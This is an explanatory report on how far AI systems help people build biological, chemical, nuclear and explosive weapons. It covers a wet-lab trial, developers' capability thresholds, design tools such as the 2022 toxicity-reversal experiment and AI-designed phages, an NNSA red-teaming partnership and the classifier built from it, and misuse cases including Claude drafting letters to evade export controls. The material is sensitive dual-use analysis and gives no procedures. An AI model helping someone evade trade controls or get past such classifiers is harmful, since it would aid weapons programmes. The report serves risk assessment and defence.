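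Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the sequence. By the trial's own statistical test, at least 13 of the 77 people in the chatbot group would have had to complete it for the benefit to be significant. Ten completions, twice as many as in the internet group, would not have been significant.

A real effect can also go undetected through bad luck, so researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. With about 76 people in each group and a completion rate of 6.6% without AI, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

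2.49 × √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] = 0.134, or 13.4 percentage points

The expression under the root measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance. The 2.49 comes from the trial's significance test and the 80% standard. Chatbots would therefore have had to roughly triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues' own calculation gave a similar result, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

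The trial is more informative about large gains. The upper end of the interval for the core sequence is 6.9 percentage points, well below the 15 points that forecasters expected and also below Righetti's laboratory standard of ten extra successes per hundred graduates. (Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors.) The comparison with that standard is loose because most participants had not graduated and they had only eight weeks. Still, chatbots from mid-2025 probably fell short of it for beginners like these.

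Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly interprets the result as grounds for some confidence that there was no large effect. People who cite the trial as proof that chatbots don't help overstate the result, because even doubling the chance of success at the production step would double an attacker's overall chance of success if nothing else changed.

In practice, other steps may limit the gain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that chatbots made people five times as likely to succeed. They thought this would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only informed guesses, but they show that the forecasters did not expect attacks to increase in proportion to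 laboratory success.

### Why the chatbots did not help more

One explanation for the small uplift is that the chatbots provided enough information, but the beginners lacked the manual skill to use it. The DNA task seemed to support this. Sixty people in the chatbot group requested materials and, according to the original analysis, 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which suggested that most people failed during the lab work.

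In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and chatbot conversations and found that bad advice had caused many of the failures. They noticed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In the participants' last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose attempts could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% in the original count.

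The figure for all 60 people would probably have been lower than 41%, because those who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis weakens the idea that tacit knowledge was the main barrier, but practical skill remained a problem, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), another SecureBio article, goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

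Choosing pieces of DNA is a computing problem, so better models should stop making this sort of mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of the errors that misled people in the trial and give better answers to badly written questions. This is good reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift. However, this evidence comes from testing what models answer rather than what people do, and the reanalysis leaves a new trial to future work.

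Unskilled prompting may also have held the participants back. Their use of the chatbots ranged from almost none to very heavy, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to show a problem. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that more use would have produced more success, although it might partly reflect struggling participants asking more questions.

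Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches a technique better than reading about it. The chatbot group lost confidence in its tools between weeks two and eight, while people without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them.

The results for growing cells complicate the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. Kathleen Vogel, who doubts that AI will soon make much difference to biological weapons, sat on the trial's advisory board.

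### Stand-in tasks and the gap from real misuse

How much a laboratory trial shows about real attacks depends on how well its harmless tasks represent the work an attacker would do. Active Site's tasks were easier than that work in some ways. The organisation supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project in secret.

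In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants could not ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. An attacker might practise for years, and might start with a biology degree. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which METR (2026) also published, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effects of AI. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.)

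The lack of trials with experts is a bigger gap. The published laboratory trials have tested beginners, and the largest before Active Site's had about ten people. Experts have taken part only in planning exercises. Trained biologists can spot bad advice and ask precise questions, so they may get more from a chatbot than beginners do, and they start much closer to being able to cause harm. A null result for beginners therefore gives little reassurance about experts. *Five lessons* recommends that researchers start piloting trial designs for experts now.

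Staffing is a bigger obstacle to better trials than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both of which are sets of biology questions. The trial also needed a team of four people who could concentrate on it for more than a year.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the chatbots, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. A finding that chatbots give little help suits companies that want to sell them. But the advance registration, blind assessment and published analysis code left little room for a funder to influence the result. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

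### Developers' threshold decisions

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before long trials can finish. Several use capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, partly because of the planning trial in which the model's users scored 63%.

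OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Neither decision was a measurement of uplift. A company that thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model has crossed a threshold may sensibly turn on stronger safeguards, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a biological attack. A report that the model has crossed the threshold would then be wrong four times out of five. News that a company has "activated" its biological safeguards is therefore evidence about the company's uncertainty and caution as well as about the model.

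Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers help with making existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, covers help with novel ones. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's tests, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. The distinction is similar to that between helping newcomers and helping experts, although making a known weapon may also take a good deal of expertise.

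Anthropic said it would treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not reaching the higher threshold, CB-2. In September 2026 it decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. That month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced a newer model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

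The tests behind that judgement look different from Active Site's trial. According to the extracts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), Anthropic gave people 16 hours to write a research report with help from Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said that they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

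If those estimates are right, Mythos 5.2 cut three weeks' work to about two days. But they rest on what participants and graders believed would have happened without the model, whereas the planning and laboratory trials measured this with a control group. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, as the falling confidence of Active Site's chatbot users suggests.

The quality of the reports supports Anthropic's decision, as none scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Such help could save an expert a lot of time without replacing the expert's judgement, and the CB-2 threshold is about replacing that judgement.

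Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic does not say what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also doubted that these tests would give warning of a sudden change. Each new model has done slightly better than the last, and each time the company has reasonably decided that a small improvement is not enough to cross the threshold. If someone finds a way round the models' poor judgement, perhaps by combining them with other software, the models could suddenly become much more useful between tests.

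Another reason for caution is that Anthropic designs the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether its own product has crossed it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes. Updating a threshold makes decisions about successive models harder to compare, though it may be sensible as understanding improves. A company has a commercial reason to find its model safe enough to sell, but it may also gain from making the model sound formidable, so the direction of any bias is not obvious.

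Outsiders can do little to check the companies' test results. MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on tests that require expert participants, and it knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026. Repeating a test with experts would take skilled volunteers, money and a version of the model without its safeguards. *Five lessons* proposes running laboratory trials alongside the companies' own quicker tests, ideally every six months, to check whether those tests are right. A company may release several models in six months, so even on that schedule people would start using some models before they had been tested in a laboratory.

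## AI tools that design chemicals, proteins and genomes

AI companies test their chatbots for dangerous abilities, but such checks are rare for design tools, most of which come from universities and other research institutions. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,100 AI models trained on biological data, which found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of them. Most of these models pose no substantial risk; one that sorts microscope images of cells, for example, has little need for safeguards. The concern is the few models that could help someone make a new poison or a more dangerous virus.

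### How a design tool works

A design tool learns from examples. A drug-discovery model learns from known molecules and measurements of what they do in the body. Protein and genome models learn from sequences, the strings of chemical "letters" that specify proteins and genes. The model learns which combinations tend to occur and what they tend to do, and can then propose molecules or sequences that were not among its examples.

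Many proposals are useless, so the software scores them, for instance by predicting how strongly each molecule would act on a chosen protein, and keeps the best. A high score means only that a substance is more likely to do what researchers want, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* explains. Someone still has to make the substance in a laboratory and test it. The results can go back into the model as new examples. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes recent systems that automate much of this cycle for proteins.

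Drug designers have to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. Suppose a very simple program rates each molecule from 0 to 1 for useful activity and from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and subtracts the second number from the first. Molecule A has an activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1, while molecule B has an activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.9:

Avoiding toxicity: A = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7; B = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1

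Seeking toxicity: A = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9; B = 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7

Changing the minus to a plus moves the poisonous molecule from the bottom of the list to the top. A developer could prevent this by removing the toxicity predictions, but the program would then propose more drugs that harm patients.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare diseases, tried this reversal on its own software. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to tell a conference how drug-discovery AI could be misused. The company's researchers had never considered such misuse before the invitation, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by its chief executive, Sean Ekins. The slides reproduce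 the start of the article that Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins published about the experiment in 2022.

Urbina and colleagues made the program reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and steered it towards compounds like a well-known nerve agent. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules that met their chosen score. These included several known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Scientific American reports that the work needed only some programming, open data and a 2015 Mac computer.

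The 40,000 molecules are predictions. Nobody made any of them or tested whether they were toxic, and their number depends on the score the researchers chose as a cut-off. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and they decided not even to narrow down the list by computer.

The known agents on the list are the best evidence that the predictions had some value, because those substances are lethal, but they are weaker evidence about the new molecules. The researchers had aimed the program at a known type of poison, so it is not very surprising that it found others of that type. Models also tend to be less reliable for molecules unlike the examples they were trained on, and a molecule predicted to be more toxic than any known agent may be very unlike those examples.

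Critics mostly doubted that anyone could turn the list into weapons. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay agrees that people could misuse such software but thinks an AI-generated chemical agent is very unlikely to become a real threat. One reason is that no model can reliably predict whether a molecule is practical to make. Urbina and colleagues had trained their program mainly on drug-like molecules that chemists can make, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

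Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an essay written a month after the article came out, adds that a new compound has to be stable and that someone must find the raw materials and manufacture it. Such obstacles help explain why AI had not yet produced miracle drugs, and the essay concludes that AI was unlikely to produce miracle poisons soon either. This comparison probably overstates the difficulty of making poisons, since a drug has to help patients without hurting them and win regulatory approval.

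Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who made similar points about biological weapons, told Scientific American that what works in theory may fail in practice, as had happened repeatedly in past weapons programmes. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software without evidence that it would readily help someone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons work. Urbina and Ekins saw the experiment as a first step in drawing attention to misuse, and Ekins stressed that the tools have a lot of value.

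*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, describes the result more precisely than most press coverage did. It says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, and that this danger exists whether or not the molecules are toxic. The experiment did not show that AI had invented 40,000 chemical weapons.

A terrorist group would probably gain little from a list like this. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, which chemists had known about for decades, and a group that can't make a known nerve agent is unlikely to find an untested one easier to make. A state with skilled chemists might have more use for a new agent, because other countries' detectors and treatments are designed for known ones.

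The result reached diplomats quickly. Ekins lists a White House discussion in March 2022, a talk to the Australia Group in Paris that June, and an invitation the same month to a workshop on AI in chemistry that the OPCW helped to organise in The Hague. This may be partly because the work began with the Spiez conferences, which exist to connect scientists with people who work on arms control, as Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues explain in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022).

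Publishing the experiment was itself a risk. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the article before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut some details. Ekins says publication got more people to think about dual use, but he still asks in his slides whether the article should have been published.

### AI-designed viruses

In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the first complete genomes designed by AI. They used Evo, a family of models that work somewhat like ChatGPT but learn from DNA instead of text. The training data contained about nine trillion DNA letters from millions of animals, plants, microbes and viruses, according to the New York Times (2026).

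The team prompted Evo to generate new versions of ΦX174, a bacteriophage that infects only the bacterium *E. coli*. The phage's genome has 5,386 letters and 11 genes, compared with over three billion letters in a human genome. Designing it is still much harder than designing one protein, because the genes have to work together. Kovac points out in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that a single change can disable the whole virus.

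Evo generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. According to McCarty's *AI-Designed Phages*, the researchers selected 302 of them and managed to build 285. Sixteen of those produced working viruses, a success rate of 5.6%. This rate applies only to designs the researchers had picked as the most promising, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have worked.

The 16 viruses differed moderately from known ones. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports between 67 and 392 mutations in each, compared with its nearest natural relative. The one with 392 was 93% identical to that relative, different enough to count as a new species under some definitions. Some of the viruses multiplied faster than ΦX174. Mixtures of the new viruses also overcame three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, a result relevant to the researchers' goal of treating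 infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told the New York Times that the viruses were not radically new and relied on the same biology as natural ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a similar limit for Evo 2, the newer model, whose working phage genomes stay close to known sequences. It adds that this does not remove the safety concerns. A close relative of a harmful virus may also be harmful.

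As a precaution, Evo's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect humans and similar ones that infect other animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute says that Evo therefore cannot generate human viral sequences. In a commentary that Kovac quotes, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the precaution commendable but warned that other people could partly undo it. It is unclear how easily they could do so and how well the altered model would work.

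The precaution would also protect less if a model could design a dangerous virus from general data. Allison Berke of RAND says in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* (Pappas) that researchers do not know whether a model would need data on flu viruses in particular to recreate the 1918 pandemic virus. Evo 2's developers released it openly, so they have little control over what others do with it.

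Even with the missing data, designing a human virus would be a different problem, because no safe test can show how well a new virus would spread among people. The phage researchers could test their designs quickly and harmlessly by checking whether they killed bacteria in a dish. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

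These phages are almost certainly the "new viruses" mentioned at the Biological Weapons Convention in 2026. On 17 August, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, who chairs the convention's working group, mentioned recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records the remark without a reference to a specific study. *Science* had published the Arc Institute's paper on 6 August, and Scientific American's headline the next day used nearly the same words as the ambassador.

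The reports were recent, but the researchers had posted the first version of the paper eleven months earlier. The ambassador was therefore describing the same 16 phages, not a second, more advanced result. A delegate who heard only the phrase "new viruses" could easily have imagined viruses that infect people.

### Which abilities deserve testing

Most biological models are harmless, so testing all of them for every possible misuse would waste much effort. To narrow the task, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that testers judge models by what they can do, rather than by whether they deal with a pathogen on an official list, and begin with abilities that could lead to a pandemic.

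They object to lists because dangerous properties can appear in unlisted organisms, such as a newly designed virus, and because lists can make people feel safer than they are. Lists still work well for controlling access to whole organisms, for example at customs. The American policy on risky biology released in July 2026 shows the difficulty. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern" is involved, and Hanke told the New York Times that experts do not agree on how to judge a virus that nobody has seen before.

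Pannu and colleagues would first test for abilities such as designing changes that make a human pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape existing immunity. They prioritize contagious diseases because poisons and non-contagious agents, however lethal, do not spread beyond the people exposed to them. This is a sensible way to prevent the most deaths, but it gives lower priority to toxic-molecule generators like the one from 2022, even though chemical attacks have been more common than biological ones.

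By May 2025, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the abilities that Pannu and colleagues gave as examples, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. Researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules only on computers. The count may be out of date because the Arc Institute's phages came later that year. However, those phages infect only bacteria, so they do not directly demonstrate any of the pandemic-related abilities.

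Testing these models is harder than testing a chatbot, because a model that outputs DNA sequences cannot answer exam questions. Testers can instead give it a computing task, such as predicting the effect of a mutation that scientists have already measured. But only a laboratory experiment can show whether a new design works, and building a dangerous one to find out could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. Pannu and colleagues therefore favour testing with harmless stand-ins. The Arc Institute's experiment was in effect a test of this kind, but it is unknown how far its 5.6% success rate applies to other viruses.

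### Who gains from design tools

Skilled laboratories gain most from design tools because they can do the work that comes before and after the design. The phage researchers had to choose a suitable virus, write new software to check its genes, and select a few hundred of 700,000 candidates to build. They then built and tested 285. A beginner using the same model would have had little idea what to do with the sequences it generated.

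Laboratory capacity matters as much as judgement when most designs fail. If each selected design has a 5.6% chance of working, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 50 has a 94% chance of at least one success, compared with 25% for someone who can test only five. CAS, a scientific information service, says that for longer genomes the number of designs to build and test grows much faster than the cost of computing. Better models could raise the success rate, but for now the need to test many designs favours organisations with money, equipment and time.

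States have all of these, and a government could assign enough staff to test hundreds of designs in secret, which few terrorist groups could do. Design tools therefore seem more likely to strengthen an existing weapons programme than to enable a new attacker.

### Language models that operate the tools

This could change if language models learn to run design tools for people who cannot use them. An AI agent could choose the software, enter the data, read the results and try again, while its user only describes the goal. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who helped write Pannu and colleagues' paper, told Pappas that future agents might coach non-experts in biological design.

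Several results from 2026 suggest that AI agents can already do much of the computer work. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes an agent that operates Rosetta, a leading program for modelling proteins. The agent proposed designs, examined the results and improved the designs over several rounds. It matched specialised AI models and human experts on the tasks tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that Anthropic's Claude designed new binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) by itself, and that laboratory experiments confirmed that they worked.

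Written instructions alone often failed to get Agent Rosetta's language model to produce commands that Rosetta could use, so the researchers built a special environment to connect them. Building such an environment takes expertise, but it only has to be done once. If specialists publish it, people who could never have built it may still be able to use it.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of this combination. It tested 15 language models on protein design tasks that involved looking up protein structures, generating sequences and checking the designs. Seven models refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the rest.

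Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, but still plan inconsistently and have trouble combining biological knowledge with tool use. The refusals make the results harder to interpret, because a model that refuses may be capable of the work. The two highest-scoring models are also older, so the results may understate what newer ones can do.

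None of this measures what a novice could achieve with an agent. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that novices using language models usually did worse on biology tasks than the models did alone. They infer that the best results on many such tasks may need no human help. If so, a user's lack of skill would matter much less for computer-based work than it does now.

Skill would still matter in the laboratory. An AI agent might well have prevented the wrong choices of DNA that stopped many beginners in Active Site's trial. But even with a perfect protein design, the user would have to do the same laboratory work, unless they could pay someone else to do it or send the design to an automated laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order may also check what customers order.

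One reason for doubt, given in an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, is that people have said since the 1980s that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons. AI agents differ from most of those technologies, however, because they can operate other tools. Hanke and colleagues write that combining design models with agents and automated laboratories adds to dual-use concerns, because someone could use each round of laboratory results to make a pathogen more harmful.

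Berke told Pappas that researchers do not have a good sense of how fast AI's ability to design viruses is improving. The first signs might come years before a model could design any virus on request, or only six months before.

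## Nuclear material, explosives, drones and cyberattacks

How much AI can help someone make or use a weapon depends partly on what the weapon requires. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that only large industrial plants produce. A home-made bomb or an armed drone needs goods that people can buy. A cyberattack needs only computers and code, so an AI system can in principle carry out every step itself. The public record roughly fits this pattern, with no case of AI helping anyone make a nuclear weapon, a few cases involving explosives, rockets and drones, and a great many involving cyberattacks.

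### Why information rarely limits a nuclear weapon

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear bomb. They had doctorates but no experience of weapons work and no access to classified information. Within three years they had a credible design. The exercise, known as the Nth Country Experiment, suggests that decades before AI chatbots existed, a small team could learn enough from published work to design a bomb.

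Producing the material is much harder. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope a bomb needs, and raising that share usually takes thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes a little at a time. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a separate plant must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than four-fifths of its money on the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

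A terrorist group could not realistically build such plants, so it would have to steal or buy the material. Without the material, it could not succeed, however good the advice it received.

A state can build the plants, but AI will help it get a bomb sooner only by speeding up the slowest part of the work. Suppose a government needs eight years to build an enrichment plant and produce enough uranium, and designs the bomb during three of those years. If AI halves the design time, the government still waits eight years. If AI instead shortens the industrial work by a fifth, perhaps by helping engineers find faults in centrifuges, the bomb is ready about 19 months earlier.

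A language model could help a new nuclear state write software to simulate how a weapon design would behave, but this is probably less useful than it sounds because the programmers would need experimental results to check the predictions against. Established nuclear powers have data from hundreds of test explosions, while a new nuclear state has none and would reveal its programme by conducting a test.

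AI could help more with buying equipment and hiding what it is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find foreign intermediaries who could supply European goods, and to draft enquiries that hid the real customer. The manager also used Claude to write briefings for their director, which openly described the aim as getting round European trade controls.

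The goods in that case included magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew, with no sign of a link to nuclear weapons. But the methods are similar to those of past nuclear smugglers, such as the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Libya through front companies long before language models existed. Claude mostly did the work of a clerk. It compared prices, merged spreadsheets and wrote letters in three languages. A secret programme would value this because it would need fewer clerks who might reveal it. Anthropic says such activity is hard to spot because each request looks mundane by itself.

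A dirty bomb can use radioactive sources found in hospitals and industry worldwide, so it doesn't require an enrichment plant. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what it was, and four people died of radiation exposure. The main protection is control over the sources. AI might help someone locate a poorly guarded source or plan a theft, but it would be little help with the device itself, which is conceptually simple.

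### What AI offers inspectors

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors already use AI. The agency's liaison officer, Tracy Brown, described this work at a UN meeting in October 2024, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. The amount of material under the agency's supervision had grown by 25% in a decade, and its resources were limited. Machine-learning software therefore scans surveillance video from nuclear sites and flags events for a person to review, such as the unexpected removal of a cask. The agency has also trained its own models to search news reports, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of secret nuclear work.

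The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning for a similar purpose, to pick out explosions in the data from its 306 stations.

Trade records are a harder problem because almost every shipment is legitimate. Suppose a customs agency screens a million shipments, 20 of which are going to a secret programme. A model that catches 95% of the illicit shipments and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 19 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, which is more than anyone could investigate.

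Combining sources greatly reduces the number of false alerts. If the agency checks the flagged buyers against satellite images, and this second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 18 correct alerts and 100 false ones remain, which a small team could follow up. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a large, legal chemical company may look suspicious in both its purchase records and satellite images.

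Better software also cannot get inspectors into a site that a government closes to them or does not declare. In those cases, AI helps only if the site leaves some trace that outsiders can see.

### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States disagreed about access for inspectors, among other subjects, at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty's 191 states parties normally review it every five years. The four-week conference ended on 22 May and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

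The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to disagreements over Iran. The American delegate said that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and was refusing to give inspectors access and information. Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel, which had attacked the country, of misusing the conference to distort reality. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) also lists Iran's programme and the conflict in the Middle East among the main disputes. The argument concerned uranium, inspections and military attacks, and hardly touched on what Iranian scientists knew.

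The drafts dealt with new technology mainly as it relates to states that already have nuclear weapons. An early version referred to keeping humans in control of these weapons and to the danger that emerging technologies could interfere with communications and command. The fourth revision contained neither passage and instead encouraged discussion of the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command.

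Those passages address the fear that AI could mislead a leader in a crisis or help to launch a weapon. The United Nations account mentions no draft passage on the separate risk that AI could help another state build a bomb. Reports that the conference "dropped AI" therefore concern nuclear command, and do not show that governments considered and dismissed the proliferation risk.

At the October 2024 meeting where Brown spoke, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that AI combined with technologies such as 3D printing could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for terrorists and states. She was speaking of all such weapons together, but most of the evidence for her claim concerns biology and chemistry.

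The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, as Nakamitsu pointed out after the conference. But its members will not hold another review until 2031, a longer wait than the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of this conference.

### A filter for nuclear questions

The most concrete step against nuclear misuse of chatbots was a partnership between Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. It began in April 2024. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in a secure setting. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was not too secret for the company to use.

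Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The agency and the company could not test it together on real conversations, because the agency had to protect its secrets and the company its users' privacy. They used artificial prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

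The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear matters.

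When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it raised false alarms about people discussing news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous questions, but in the example Anthropic gives, they came from the company's own testers, who did not know the classifier was running.

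The August 2025 announcement of the classifier does not report what NNSA's testers got from Claude, so it is not evidence that the model could have helped anyone build a bomb. The filter makes sense as a precaution even if the chance of that is small, since it has few drawbacks and few people have a legitimate need for the answers it blocks. However, it does not prevent anyone from using an open-weight model instead.

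### Two bombers who used chatbots

Explosives are much easier to obtain than uranium, and investigators have found records showing that attackers who used them also used AI. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries.

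Six days later the Las Vegas police said that he had used ChatGPT while preparing. He asked it about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

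The chatbot probably did not change the outcome. Livelsberger had years of military training, and a federal explosives official said the device was less sophisticated than expected from someone with his experience. He could probably have found the same answers with a search engine, perhaps a little more slowly.

The other case is the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. The US Justice Department accused Daniel Park of supplying Bartkus with materials. According to its criminal complaint against Park, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had looked up how to make powerful explosions.

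Park then stayed with Bartkus for about two weeks, and the complaint alleges that they experimented together in the garage. It also alleges that Park had already shipped him a large amount of material for explosives. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested these claims. If they are true, Bartkus had a supplier and a partner to practise with, and both probably mattered more than anything the chatbot told him.

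These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that chatbots provide uplift. If a third of adults ask chatbots for practical advice, about a third of bombers may do so too, even if the advice makes no difference. Police have found search histories on attackers' computers for years because attackers use search engines like everyone else. The number of such cases will rise as chatbots spread, whether or not attacks become easier.

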